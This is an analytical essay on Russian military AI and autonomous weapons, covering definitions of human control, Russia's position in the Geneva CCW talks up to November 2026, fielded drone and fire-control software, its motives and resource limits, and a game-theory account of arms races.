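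American policy gives only limited support to the claim about American intentions. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it makes many autonomous weapons subject to extra review by senior officials. The January 2023 revision kept the requirement for human judgment. A Russian reader could fairly conclude that Washington wanted to remain free to develop autonomous weapons, but not that it had decided to give up human control of its weapons.

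More recent American statements are more favorable to autonomy. The Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a paper that the United States submitted to the UN talks on 4 November 2026. In that paper, American diplomats argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

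China's position on autonomous weapons was ambiguous from the start. In April 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. They also defined these weapons narrowly, as machines that nobody could switch off and that could learn to exceed human expectations, so a ban would not cover an ordinary drone with an off switch. Chinese military theorists write openly of a future in which autonomous weapons do the fighting. On 29 October 2026 China abstained when a UN committee voted to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons.

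Whether human control loses battles depends on the task. Suppose one operator supervises 30 drones, each drone reports a possible target every five minutes, and checking a report takes 20 seconds. That creates ten minutes of checking every five minutes, so the army needs two operators, or three to allow for breaks, which it can provide. But if the enemy jams the radio link, extra operators don't help, and a drone that can finish its attack alone has a real advantage. Autonomy also has a real advantage in air defence against missiles that arrive within seconds. A few minutes of human thought make little difference when planning an offensive over several days.

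Whether a treaty could stop the United States and China depends partly on Russia. The measure passed in committee by 163 votes to 5, with nine abstentions. Russia voted against it, as did the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. A Russian official who opposes binding rules and then cites their absence as a reason to build autonomous weapons is citing a situation his own government helped create.

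The argument therefore supports greater autonomy for certain jobs, especially where jamming or speed leaves no time for a person to intervene, but not full autonomy everywhere. Some Russian writing draws the broader conclusion anyway. The January 2021 article by three colonels imagined AI systems forming their own kill chains. It belongs to a line of thought that, according to Edmonds and colleagues, usually ends in speculation about replacing people entirely in smaller battlefield operations. Nadibaidze rejects the idea of inevitability, arguing that technology follows no fixed path and that policymakers decide how to use it. But she thinks Russian and American officials face similar questions about autonomous weapons, and that this keeps a competitive cycle going.

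Russians also expect more autonomy for reasons that would remain even if the United States and China renounced autonomous weapons. In 2021 Viktor Bondarev, a former head of Russia's Aerospace Forces, cited the country's demographic problems and said that losing a robot mattered less than losing a soldier. Davydov thought that no country that wanted its people to stop dying in battle would give up combat robots.

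### Where human control ends

Edmonds and colleagues could not find a point in Russian military thinking where human control ends and independent machine action begins. One reason is that Russian writers use "control" to mean several things: choosing a target, approving a shot, being able to call off an attack, or setting the area and time in which a weapon may operate. An author who promises human control may mean only the last of these.

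Official definitions do not clearly separate autonomous weapons from remotely controlled ones. The Defence Ministry's encyclopedia describes a robotic system as one that can act "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop", and it does not distinguish armed robots from unarmed ones. Nadibaidze quotes a working definition from the ministry that covers unmanned equipment used under remote control, autonomously or both, so it includes machines that an operator steers the whole time. But it excludes munitions, and therefore drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target, which are one of the most likely kinds of autonomous weapon.

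Suppose a crew sends such a drone to search a square ten kilometres across for an hour and attack any artillery it finds. Five minutes later, jamming cuts the link. Under the Pentagon's definition the drone is an autonomous weapon, because it selects its target without further human intervention, but under the Russian working definition it is not. Abramov would probably accept the mission only if the crew was certain about the target before launch, which is impossible because nobody has found the artillery yet.

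A 2021 experiment came close to the boundary between human control and full autonomy. A drone found a target and sent the coordinates to a ground vehicle, which would decide whether to attack. A human operator could watch everything through the cameras, but the published account, as Nadibaidze summarises it, does not explain what he could have done to stop the vehicle if it had chosen wrongly.

The vagueness about human control may also be useful. The president has said that people must stay in control, so an officer can hardly write that they will not. But an officer who expects the enemy to jam every radio link has reason to want weapons that work alone. As long as nobody defines human control, officers can argue for such weapons without contradicting the president. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also open to interpretation, though the Pentagon at least distinguishes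 weapons that choose their own targets from those that attack only targets a person has chosen.

### The Defence Ministry's 2022 concept

The Defence Ministry had a chance to draw the line between human control and full autonomy in July 2022, when it adopted its concept for weapons that use AI. The concept's title, as Russia gave it in a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, refers to the "Development and Use of Weapons Systems with AI Technologies". This suggests that the concept covers both designers and users, and applies to all weapons with AI, a much wider group than autonomous weapons.

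The submission names the concept but describes none of its provisions. A foreign government reading the submission would not learn whether the concept requires an operator, how it defines human control, or who checks that designers comply. The concept is also easy to confuse with a separate, earlier Russian concept on regulating AI and robotics up to 2024. Russtrat's *Moscow is not on the side of killer robots*, a Russian commentary from 2021, cites the earlier concept as evidence that Russia supports human control over robots.

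The submission is more informative about Russia's general view of control, although it does not attribute that view to the concept. It lists eight ways to exercise control:

- making the system more reliable and tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale the system operates
- intervening in time and switching it off
- testing it in real operating conditions
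- allowing only trained people to operate it
- controlling its production
- controlling its disposal

Only one of the submission's eight conditions for human control requires that someone be able to act after the weapon has started its mission. A factory inspector who rejects faulty circuit boards also exercises control in the submission's sense, perhaps years before anyone uses the weapon. A drone whose link is jammed could meet the other seven conditions, and the submission does not state whether a weapon must meet all eight.

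Another passage requires a control system that allows intervention by "a human operator or the upper-level control system". That upper-level system could be another machine. A stricter passage lists continuous monitoring by an operator who can end a mission in an emergency among the measures that states could take to reduce risks. But the submission presents this as a possible precaution, and insists that each state should choose its own forms of control, including indirect ones.

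Russia is clearer about who is responsible. The official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use must answer for it and needs to understand how the weapon works. This rule gives commanders a reason to be careful, although it could be very difficult to prove that an officer should have foreseen a machine's mistake.

Russia's diplomatic language seems to have hardened. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues at CNA wrote that Russia supported "meaningful human control" as a possible point of agreement with other countries. In a paper submitted to the UN talks around the same time, Russia promised human control of autonomous weapons however advanced they became, but left each state to decide what form that control would take. In its 2025 submission, Russia called it inappropriate even to bring the phrase "meaningful human control" into the discussion, saying that it has no basis in law and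 only politicises the debate. Either Russia changed its mind, or Edmonds and colleagues took Russia's general support for human control as support for a phrase it never liked.

### Russia's case against binding rules

Governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A group of government experts has met there since 2017. It works by consensus, so any country can block a decision.

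Russia has long insisted on settling definitions first. The Russian Federation (2018) argued that progress would be difficult without a working definition, and wanted to keep existing highly automated weapons separate from future ones. By 2025 it wanted a definition that allowed for future technology, did not rely on functions alone, did not hold back research, and made sense to engineers, soldiers, lawyers and ethicists. Each demand is reasonable, but in a group where every member has a veto, together they give Russia many grounds for rejecting any definition the others propose.

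Russia's main legal argument is that existing law is enough. The Russian Federation (2024) told the other parties that humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war, fully applies to autonomous weapons and needs no adaptation. *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, traces this position partly to 11 principles that the experts affirmed by consensus in 2019. Critics agree that the law applies but doubt that it is sufficient. A commander must judge before an attack whether it would harm too many civilians, which is hard to do if he cannot predict what his weapon will attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people.

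Russian diplomats also argue that machines may protect civilians better than soldiers do, because machines do not get tired or frightened and may aim more accurately. This is plausible for a radar that tracks missiles over the sea, but much less so for a drone that must distinguish a fighter from a farmer with a shovel. The 2025 submission includes no test results for either case.

In 2017 Russia called autonomous weapons "as yet non-existent" and said it was premature to discuss rules for them. Edmonds and colleagues report that critics called this hypocritical, because Russian arms companies were among the most active in developing such weapons. Shoigu's announcement in 2021 made the position harder to defend. In its 2025 submission, which covers military AI more broadly, Russia does not repeat the claim that autonomous weapons do not yet exist, but it still considers new rules premature.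 Russia now fights with drones that reportedly choose their own targets.

Critics also object to Russia's conduct in the talks. Russia defends the expert group as the best place to discuss autonomous weapons, and the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) explained a vote against a UN General Assembly resolution by accusing its sponsors of undermining the group. But Russia has repeatedly obstructed meetings under the same convention. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute for peace research, many states and observers regarded Russia's opposition in 2022 as part of a systematic, politically motivated reluctance to let the talks achieve anything. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure in November 2024 unless the meeting restricted observers, so the parties could meet only informally. Varella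 writes for a disarmament campaign whose members wanted to attend.

Russia's best reply is that a protocol binds only the countries that join it, so one that Russia, the United States and China all refused to join would not cover most of the relevant weapons. Supporters of a protocol can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it in war and had 111 parties by May 2026.

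### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The experts adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, so Russia did not block it. The report describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which a person has decided on both the specific target and the moment of attack. This agreed description weakens Russia's old complaint that the subject of the talks is unclear.

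日本時事新聞 also lists the report's safeguards. States should keep weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. Responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Most of this was already in Russia's 2025 submission, so Moscow conceded little by accepting it. The Red Cross objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit.

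The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with these results. A dispute over observers disrupted the opening day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The United States preferred a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029.

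*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the last night of bargaining, which took place behind closed doors. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and then any promise that the result would be binding. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its chief delegate reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold supports a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but this account fits Russia's written position that new rules are premature.

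The conference adopted its final document by consensus, so what Russia accepted is clearer. The experts must now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without deciding its legal nature in advance. Their previous task, quoted in a CCW (2025) meeting document, was only to formulate "a set of elements" for one. Russia has therefore agreed to help draft a text, though not to be bound by it, and to discuss whether humanitarian law needs further development, after years of arguing that it does not.

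The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028. Their report must recommend whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The report also needs consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block that recommendation.

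## What Russia has built and which motives explain it

On 5 December 2026 Putin told young scientists in St Petersburg that the Defence Ministry was renewing old structures and creating new ones, "above all" with the use of AI. RIA Novosti reports that he mentioned two purposes, commanding troops and finding new means of fighting. He named no system, quantity or date. Individual programmes are better evidence than such speeches of how far fear of the United States has shaped Russia's forces, because one can check when they began, what they are for and whether they work.

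### Robots before the full-scale war

Russia's present effort began in 2012, when the Defence Ministry opened a centre for testing military robots and the government founded the Advanced Research Foundation as a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for risky research. In 2014 the ministry adopted its classified robotics programme. The programme's best-known goal, reported by Nadibaidze, was to make 30 per cent of Russia's combat power partly or fully autonomous by 2025. The goal is hard to check because "combat power" has no obvious unit. Counting vehicles would give a very different answer from counting destroyed targets.

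The early results were poor. In 2018 the army sent the Uran-9, an armed robot the size of a small tank, to Syria, where it repeatedly lost contact with its operators and could not fire effectively on the move. Chatham House, a London think tank, described these failures in 2021 and found that people still remotely steered all of Russia's drones and ground robots except experimental prototypes. The ministry nevertheless announced a unit of Uran-9s that year.

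In September 2022, CNA's Russia analysts saw a few mine-clearing robots in the invasion of Ukraine but no armed ground robots, and they found no sign in open sources that Russian forces were using AI. They cautioned that AI is hard to detect from outside, since a drone that recognises a tank by itself looks much like one whose operator recognises it. Russian soldiers were relying on small commercial quadcopters, many supplied by volunteers, and Moscow seemed to be turning to Iran for larger drones.

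Officials also missed their goal of having the ministry's AI department start work by December 2021. They announced its creation only in August 2022, a month after the ministry adopted its concept for weapons that use AI. According to CNA's analysts, the ministry wanted the department to bring together research scattered among the ministry's own departments, its institutes and the arms companies.

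### From one grand network to small programs

Russian planners had long hoped to join every sensor, commander and weapon in one automated system. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how this plan stalled. Work began in the early 2000s with standards for terminology, data and equipment. In 2013 the defense ministry adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, to replace Microsoft Windows in its command systems. A version of the system for front-line units appeared in exercises in 2016 and went into production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable, units could not combine their equipment properly, and jamming disrupted it.

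CSIS blames the ministry's organisation more than its technology. Soviet-era state institutes, which are good at missiles and jamming equipment, also design software. They collect requirements from many offices, largely on paper questionnaires, and nobody is clearly responsible for the data. As a result, engineers often start work without knowing what users need.

Russian soldiers in Ukraine improvised instead, marking targets in AlpineQuest, a map application for hikers, and sharing live drone video on Discord, a chat service for gamers. Russian authorities banned Discord in 2024, but many units kept using it through VPNs. In early 2025 a version of AlpineQuest with hidden spyware spread among Russian troops and sent out their positions and contacts. By then volunteers and civilian engineers had begun writing Russian replacements.

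The most successful replacement is a pair of programs called Glaz ("eye") and Groza ("thunderstorm"). A drone pilot places a crosshair on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates from the drone's position data and sends them to a colleague's tablet, where Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate how the gun crew should aim. After the first shell lands, the pilot marks the impact and Groza calculates a correction. According to CSIS, this has cut the time between finding a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes.

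Most of this is automation rather than AI, but it gives Russian gunners much of what they had admired in American plans for a common network. Unknown developers wrote the software in 2023. Some units were trying it by early 2024, and drone crews and artillery batteries were using it routinely by August 2025. An artillery academy now teaches it. CSIS finds that Russia often invents such tools later than Ukraine but spreads them quickly once they work.

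The ministry continues to develop its own software. In August 2025 it announced Svod, a system meant to give front-line commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, with trials due that autumn. CSIS could not tell whether Svod was new or a reworking of earlier failures. Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that the ministry still had no full system for managing drones. They estimated that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine, which was already using a system called Delta.

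Russian specialists also consider their AI much more advanced at recognising images and sounds than at processing text. On the usual scale of technological readiness, which runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use), they rate recognition at 6 to 9 and text processing at 1 to 3. Text matters because commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their planning time preparing and approving documents. Software that halved this work would cut almost three hours from a ten-hour planning process. By late 2026 the low rating probably describes the ministry's approved software better than the available technology, since anyone can download an open model that drafts and summarises documents well. CSIS found no certified military tool of this kind in use.

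### Drones and the branch that flies them

Colonel Sergei Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's new Unmanned Systems Forces, told an interviewer that drones carry out up to 80 per cent of all Russian fire missions and that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day. CSIS repeats the 80 per cent figure as fact, but its only stated source is Ishtuganov, whose branch benefits from a high number. The figure is a maximum and may include artillery fire that a drone only corrects. It also does not measure the use of AI, because people still steer most of these drones.

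If that estimate is even roughly right, Russia has in a sense passed the 30 per cent goal of 2014, but not with the kind of machines the programme had showcased. Planners had displayed armoured robots that cost as much as vehicles, whereas the army got cheap quadcopters and flying bombs, many of them designed outside the state arms industry. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) gives the example of the Molniya, a simple drone of a kind that enthusiasts first built in garages. The state paid for mass production after such designs had proved effective at the front.

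Bondar also provides the best evidence for autonomy in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined V2U attack drones found a computer able to run recognition software but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. The drones flew through jamming, chose targets, and apparently used painted markings to recognise one another and fly in groups. She concludes that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous and that Russia has kept using it despite the civilian casualties it has caused.

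The ministry is now collecting data to train more such software. In mid-2025 Andrei Belousov, an economist who replaced Shoigu as defence minister in 2024, ordered a common database of the losses that drones inflict on Ukraine. A ministry video from August 2025 shows software linking each pilot's footage to a personal number, which lets instructors follow a pilot's progress and makes it harder to invent successes. Accurate records also matter for AI, because a model trained on footage in which pilots labelled decoys as guns would learn to attack decoys.

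On 23 June 2026 Belousov told Putin and newly graduated officers that the forces were actively introducing "elements" of AI, Vesti reported. Six days later he told war correspondents that AI was one of the ministry's priority projects, according to RIA Novosti. Russian drones use AI mainly to recognise and lock on to targets and to navigate, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language service. The ministry was filling a data centre with material for all its unmanned systems, and Zvezda, its television channel, described a data store for AI in drones.

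He also set a deadline for AI in air defence. BFM.ru reports that it should produce a result by November, and that the threat from drones changes every two or three months. Sputnik gives the deadline as the end of the year, and in its account he may have been talking about mobile teams that shoot down drones. RIA Novosti's report of Putin's remarks on 5 December does not mention air defence.

On 16 July Belousov visited a command post of the "Centre" group of forces and ordered improvements to the software that assesses drone crews, according to Zvezda. The same group had shown him such software almost a year earlier. The project is therefore probably more than a publicity exercise, but it was still unfinished.

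Russia's longest-term decision on military AI concerns the State Armament Programme, a classified ten-year plan for what its forces will develop and buy. Bondar reports that in June 2025 Putin ordered that the next programme include large-scale use of AI, digital technology, and robots on land and at sea. Until contracts or weapons appear, outsiders cannot tell whether the order changed the budget or only the plan's wording.

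### Announced, fielded and confirmed

| Programme | Announced | Fielded | Evidence from outside the Russian state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaz and Groza | Russian media from 2024 | Widely by August 2025 | Users' online channels |
| V2U drone | No technical details from Moscow | Yes | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
| Svod | August 2025 | Trials due in autumn 2025 | None |
| Database of drone strikes | 2025 | In use at one command post | None |
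| AI in air defence | June 2026 | Due by November or the end of 2026 | None |
| AI in the armament programme | June 2025 | Too early | None, because the plan is classified |

The better-supported rows still need some caution. Kateryna Bondar wrote both CSIS papers and used more than 150 Russian Telegram channels for each, so one does not independently confirm the other. Volunteers who raise money on Telegram also have a reason to praise their own software. The evidence on the V2U is stronger because it comes from captured machines, although it reaches the public through Ukraine. Outsiders can confirm the most about software that helps aim weapons, and very little about the AI in troop command that Putin mentioned in December.

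### The case that competition is only part of the story

Nadibaidze disputes the usual account of an AI race mainly by pointing to Russia's domestic motives. Officials want cameras, sensors and drones to replace some of the guards on Russia's long border. The head of the state shipbuilding company planned an underwater robot to protect drilling platforms and the Arctic seabed. Robots could also make up for the shortage of recruits.

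Her case also rests partly on money. When she wrote in January 2022, Russia's military spending was below its 2015 and 2016 levels and much lower than America's or China's. Some Russian analysts therefore wanted the country to stop trying to match its opponents everywhere and concentrate on a few technologies that would matter in later decades, and AI was an obvious candidate.

Her last reason is great-power status. Putin has called leadership in AI a question of Russia's place in the world, and officials treat it as a successor to the space programme and nuclear weapons. Patents fit this explanation quite well, but they fit fear of the United States equally well, so they are not evidence for one over the other. Between 2005 and 2019 Russia produced about 2 per cent of the world's robotics patents but 17 per cent of those for military robots. A government worried mainly about a shortage of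 workers would presumably have wanted more robots in factories too.

Nadibaidze lists American developments among the reasons the ministry set more definite goals after 2014, along with progress in civilian AI and the chance to test machines in Syria. But she claims that a Russian officer would still want many of these systems if the American threat disappeared.

### The case for threat as the main driver

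The first evidence for the opposing case is that Russia copied American institutions. The Advanced Research Foundation imitated DARPA, and the ministry planned its AI department three years after the Pentagon opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Russia would not have needed a rival to DARPA if it had wanted robots only to patrol the Arctic.

Some equipment also makes most sense against American forces. The Bylina is an electronic warfare system that, according to Russian reports cited by Chatham House, can identify radio stations, radars and satellites, decide how to suppress them, and send orders to jamming units. Russia has invested in jamming because American and NATO weapons depend heavily on satellites and radio links. Worries about smuggling or a falling birth rate would not explain such a system well. Observers reported the Bylina in eastern Ukraine in 2018, before the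 full-scale invasion. Some experts doubt that its AI is very capable.

The strongest argument for fear of the United States as a motive is that it may have led to the war in Ukraine. Russian leaders describe the war as a fight against NATO, and fear of a hostile Ukraine allied with the West was at least part of their stated reason for invading. If it did lead to the war, every drone Russia has built for the war is an indirect result of that fear.

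This is a fair point about why Russia is fighting, but it doesn't explain Russia's choice of weapons. Any army that met heavy jamming would want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, whatever its leaders thought about Washington. Ukraine has developed similar guidance for the same reason. Someone who knew only what Russia feared in 2021 would probably have predicted better jammers, air defences and command networks, with little reason to expect gamers' chat software or bombs made in garages.

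Spending also complicates the question of motive. Russia's Advanced Research Foundation had an estimated budget of $63 million in 2021, while DARPA had more than $3 billion. Russia was also paying for new nuclear missiles, so its leaders may have feared American technology intensely but thought missiles were a better answer than AI.

### What the timing suggests

| Programme | Start | Motive that fits best | Reason |
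|---|---|---|---|
| Automated command network | Early 2000s | Competition with modern Western armies | Russian planners wanted faster decisions long before the comparable American project |
| Advanced Research Foundation | 2012 | Competition with the United States | DARPA was the model |
| Astra Linux in command systems | 2013 | Distrust of foreign software | The ministry acted before the sanctions of 2014 |
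| Robotics programme | 2014 | Few recruits and great-power status | Armoured robots save soldiers and look impressive |
| Bylina | By 2018 | Fear of the United States | It attacks satellite and radio links |
| AI department | Planned in 2021 | American example and the ministry's own interests | It resembles a Pentagon office and gathers scattered projects |
| Glaz and Groza | 2023 | Combat in Ukraine | Soldiers needed faster artillery fire |
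| Unmanned Systems Forces | Announced in 2024 | Combat in Ukraine | Ukraine had created such a branch months earlier |
| V2U | In combat by 2025 | Combat in Ukraine | Jamming makes remote control unreliable |
| AI in air defence | Deadline set in 2026 | Combat in Ukraine | Ukrainian drones were striking deep inside Russia |

Fear of the United States or competition with it seems to explain several of the listed programmes from before 2022, while combat seems to explain all those that began afterwards. Another analyst could reasonably assign different motives to some of them. The robotics programme is the least certain case. The Russian press reported its 30 per cent goal on 6 November 2014, nine days before the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, formally launched a drive for new military technology that included robotics. A programme of this size takes more than a few weeks to write,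 so it was hardly a response to Hagel. The United States may still have influenced it, because Russian officers had watched American drones in Afghanistan and Iraq for more than a decade, and Moscow's relations with Washington had collapsed that spring over Crimea.

Few programmes in the table respond to a particular American project. Russia's automated network resembles the Pentagon's CJADC2 but is much older, so CJADC2 cannot have prompted it. The AI department and a planned network of 292 low-orbit satellites, due by 2030, are more plausible examples. The satellites would provide internet links much as the American company SpaceX does with Starlink. Bondar compares the planned satellite network with Ukraine's use of Starlink to control sea drones. Russia seems to be responding to Starlink because it saw an opponent use it in war.

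The interests of ministries and firms explain some decisions that fear and combat do not. After the Uran-9 failed in Syria, the ministry planned a unit of them and sent some to a large exercise in 2021, although a customer interested only in results might have cancelled it. The state group Rostec and its hundreds of companies employ many people whose work depends on such orders. The state institutes also kept the job of designing command software despite years of disappointing results. The war allowed soldiers to show officials that an outsider's program worked better, which weakened these interests but did not remove them.

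Bendett's 2024 CNAS report combines two of these explanations. He finds that Russia decides what to invest in based on both what the United States and NATO emphasise and what its own forces need in Ukraine. That seems right, but battlefield needs now matter more than they did. Fear and rivalry helped persuade Russian leaders before 2022 that they needed military AI, and they still explain much of the insistence on Russian software, but battlefield experience better explains which systems soldiers received.

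Great-power status and limited money also still help explain what Russia has built. Russia now spends a far larger share of its national income on the armed forces than it did in 2021, but it still adapts free foreign models instead of building all its own. Bondar describes this as a deliberate choice of practical uses over leadership in research. Russia may equally be presenting a necessity as a choice, since it could not easily have done otherwise.

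### Sanctions, emigration and state money

Computing power is the clearest limit on Russia's AI development. Russia's AI strategy aims to raise the country's capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030, which the fastest single supercomputer reached in 2022. Comparisons with AI developers are rough because they often count simpler calculations, which give higher figures. Still, even a fourteenfold increase would leave Russia far behind the companies that train the best models.

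Russia has less trouble obtaining the small chips used in weapons. Bondar counted 705 AI-relevant parts in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from American companies, which accounted for 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory. Sanctions have made such parts more expensive and harder to obtain but have not stopped the trade, because the parts are ordinary commercial electronics. Russia can therefore put trained software on many drones more easily than it can train a large model. This helps explain why it has made more progress with military AI at the front than in headquarters.

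Russia was losing specialists before the war. In a 2021 survey that Nadibaidze cites, 53 per cent of Russian IT students said they wanted to leave the country. CNA's analysts found that the invasion made emigration much worse, despite tax breaks and cheap mortgages for IT workers. Officials and companies considered reviving a Soviet rule requiring graduates with state-funded places to work for designated employers for three years, which might keep young programmers in the country without making them more inventive.

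Russia's research output was also low. Chatham House reports that American researchers published 58 times as many papers on machine learning as Russian researchers did between 2010 and 2018. The army can use other people's published research, so the gap matters less for copying a target-recognition program than for inventing one.

State funding can concentrate effort on a priority, but it has been unreliable. A 2019 government plan called for 56.8 billion roubles for AI over about four years. Its December 2022 replacement called for 24.6 billion through 2030, roughly a quarter as much per year. Officials who control most of the money may also choose projects for political reasons. Bondar finds that Russia uses AI most successfully in companies with both civilian and military customers, because they have more varied data and can test their software more often. But CNA's analysts expected sanctions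 to make AI companies more dependent on the government and large corporations.

The war has partly made up for these weaknesses. Each day of fighting gives Russian engineers new footage, and commanders can try a program on a real target within weeks. Russia now has image recognition in its drones and probably an autonomous weapon, four years after CNA's analysts called the outlook for Russian AI "bleak" in 2022. The analysts were right about shortages of people and equipment, but an army can apparently make good use of narrow AI even if its country falls further behind in research.

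### Does weakness make Russia take more risks?

Bendett suggested in 2024 that Russia's weakness might make its AI more dangerous. The further behind the West Russia believes it is, the more vulnerable it may feel and the more risk it may accept in using AI to keep up.

Suppose a commander has 100 drones and jamming cuts the link to 80 of them. With human operators, 20 arrive and 15 hit the right target. With software that needs no link, 40 hit the right target and 10 hit something else, perhaps a civilian lorry. A commander with no other way to attack the remaining targets may accept those 10 mistakes to get 25 more hits, while one with plenty of missiles and aircraft gains little from the extra hits and has good reason to wait for better software.

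Russia's continued use of the V2U despite the civilian casualties may not support this argument. Heavy jamming and a low regard for civilian lives could explain it even if Russia did not feel it was falling behind the West. Russia is not the weaker side in Ukraine, since it has more missiles, aircraft and soldiers than its opponent, and it has often struck Ukrainian cities with weapons that people aimed.

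Russia was also willing to take risks before its setbacks in Ukraine. Chatham House noted in 2021 that the Russian military tended to test new technology in combat sooner than the Americans did. It suggested that Russia had a higher tolerance for accidents or possibly less concern for the laws of war. The army sent an unreliable Uran-9 to Syria, where Russian forces faced no technologically superior enemy.

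A system meant for war with NATO would test Bendett's argument better, because Russia really is weaker than NATO in conventional forces. As far as outsiders can tell, Russia has kept people in charge of its nuclear launch decisions even after heavy losses in Ukraine. Air defence may be a clearer test. If Russia lets the ministry's new AI fire at aircraft near NATO's borders without an operator's approval, it will have accepted a risk that the fighting in Ukraine alone does not require.

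## How each side's reactions feed a race

If Russia lets software fire at aircraft near NATO's borders without an operator's approval, NATO air forces will have to plan for it. They may send drones instead of pilots, or buy software that finds and jams Russian batteries sooner. Russian officers will then see a new threat to their air defences and a reason to make their software even faster. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, and the other responds in kind.

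The dilemma between Russia and the United States would work as a loop with four steps. The United States starts a programme, Russian officers interpret it as hostile, Russia responds with its own programme, and American officers interpret that as hostile too. The three colonels' fear of an American "global strike" is an example of the second step, and the Defence Ministry's AI department is probably an example of the third. The fourth is harder to establish, but if Americans ignore what Russia builds, there is no loop, only a Russian reaction to the United States.

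### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back from some military use of AI or to arm. Each state scores its own outcomes like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Each side does best if both hold back, because they save money and risk fewer accidents. A side that arms alone gains an advantage, but a smaller one than mutual restraint would bring. A side does worst if it holds back while its rival arms.

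The right choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore worth more only when *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it will arm, although it would prefer that nobody did and thinks its rival will probably hold back. If the rival reasons the same way, the two will start a race solely because they distrust each other.

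Ambiguous news can push a government below the threshold. Suppose Washington thinks Moscow is 80 per cent likely to hold back, odds of four to one. Russia then announces a new AI department. American analysts judge that a state planning to arm is twice as likely to make such an announcement as one planning to hold back, so the odds fall to two to one. That is a probability of two-thirds, exactly at the threshold, so Washington could go either way. A second such announcement makes the odds even, so Washington arms, and Moscow must then interpret that alarming news.

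The game changes if arming alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Arming then brings 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back gets 5 by arming and only 4 by holding back too. So both states arm and get 2 each. Reassurance no longer helps, because neither state is arming out of fear. To avoid this outcome, they would need something that changes the scores, such as a penalty for getting caught arming.

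Political leaders often talk as if the score were 5, as Putin did in his 2017 remark about ruling the world. Donald Trump did the same when he called for the United States to win a "race" to "global dominance in artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. But the score surely differs from one use of AI to another. For example, an army gains a great deal if it alone has drones immune to jamming, while a president who alone lets a machine make nuclear launch decisions gains a little speed but loses control of his most important decision.

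The value of holding back alone also matters. If it is 1 instead of 0, restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one-half. A state with plenty of missiles hidden at sea is in less danger if it misjudges its rival's AI, so it needs less trust to hold back. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that insecure states accept riskier automation, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, makes the same argument about AI. American missile defence therefore makes Russian restraint on AI harder to obtain, even if it works badly.

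### What Americans see in Russian AI

The CNA study by Edmonds and colleagues was itself part of the American response to Russia, since the Pentagon commissioned it. In *A warning to DoD*, written for the trade publication *C4ISRNET*, Eversden (2021) reported the study's finding that Russia's forces were more advanced than the United States had realised and were developing AI quickly. Eversden also reported its finding that the perceived threat from the United States, together with lessons from Syria and Ukraine, largely drove the Russian effort.

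Officials who remember the first of the two findings will want to spend more, while those who remember the second may wonder how Moscow will see the extra spending. The headline, that Russia was advancing "quicker than expected", left out the second finding.

American estimates of Russian AI can also fall. Fifteen months later, after the invasion of Ukraine, CNA's analysts called the outlook for Russian AI bleak. There is no public sign that Washington slowed any programme in response, which suggests that its programmes never depended much on estimates of Russia.

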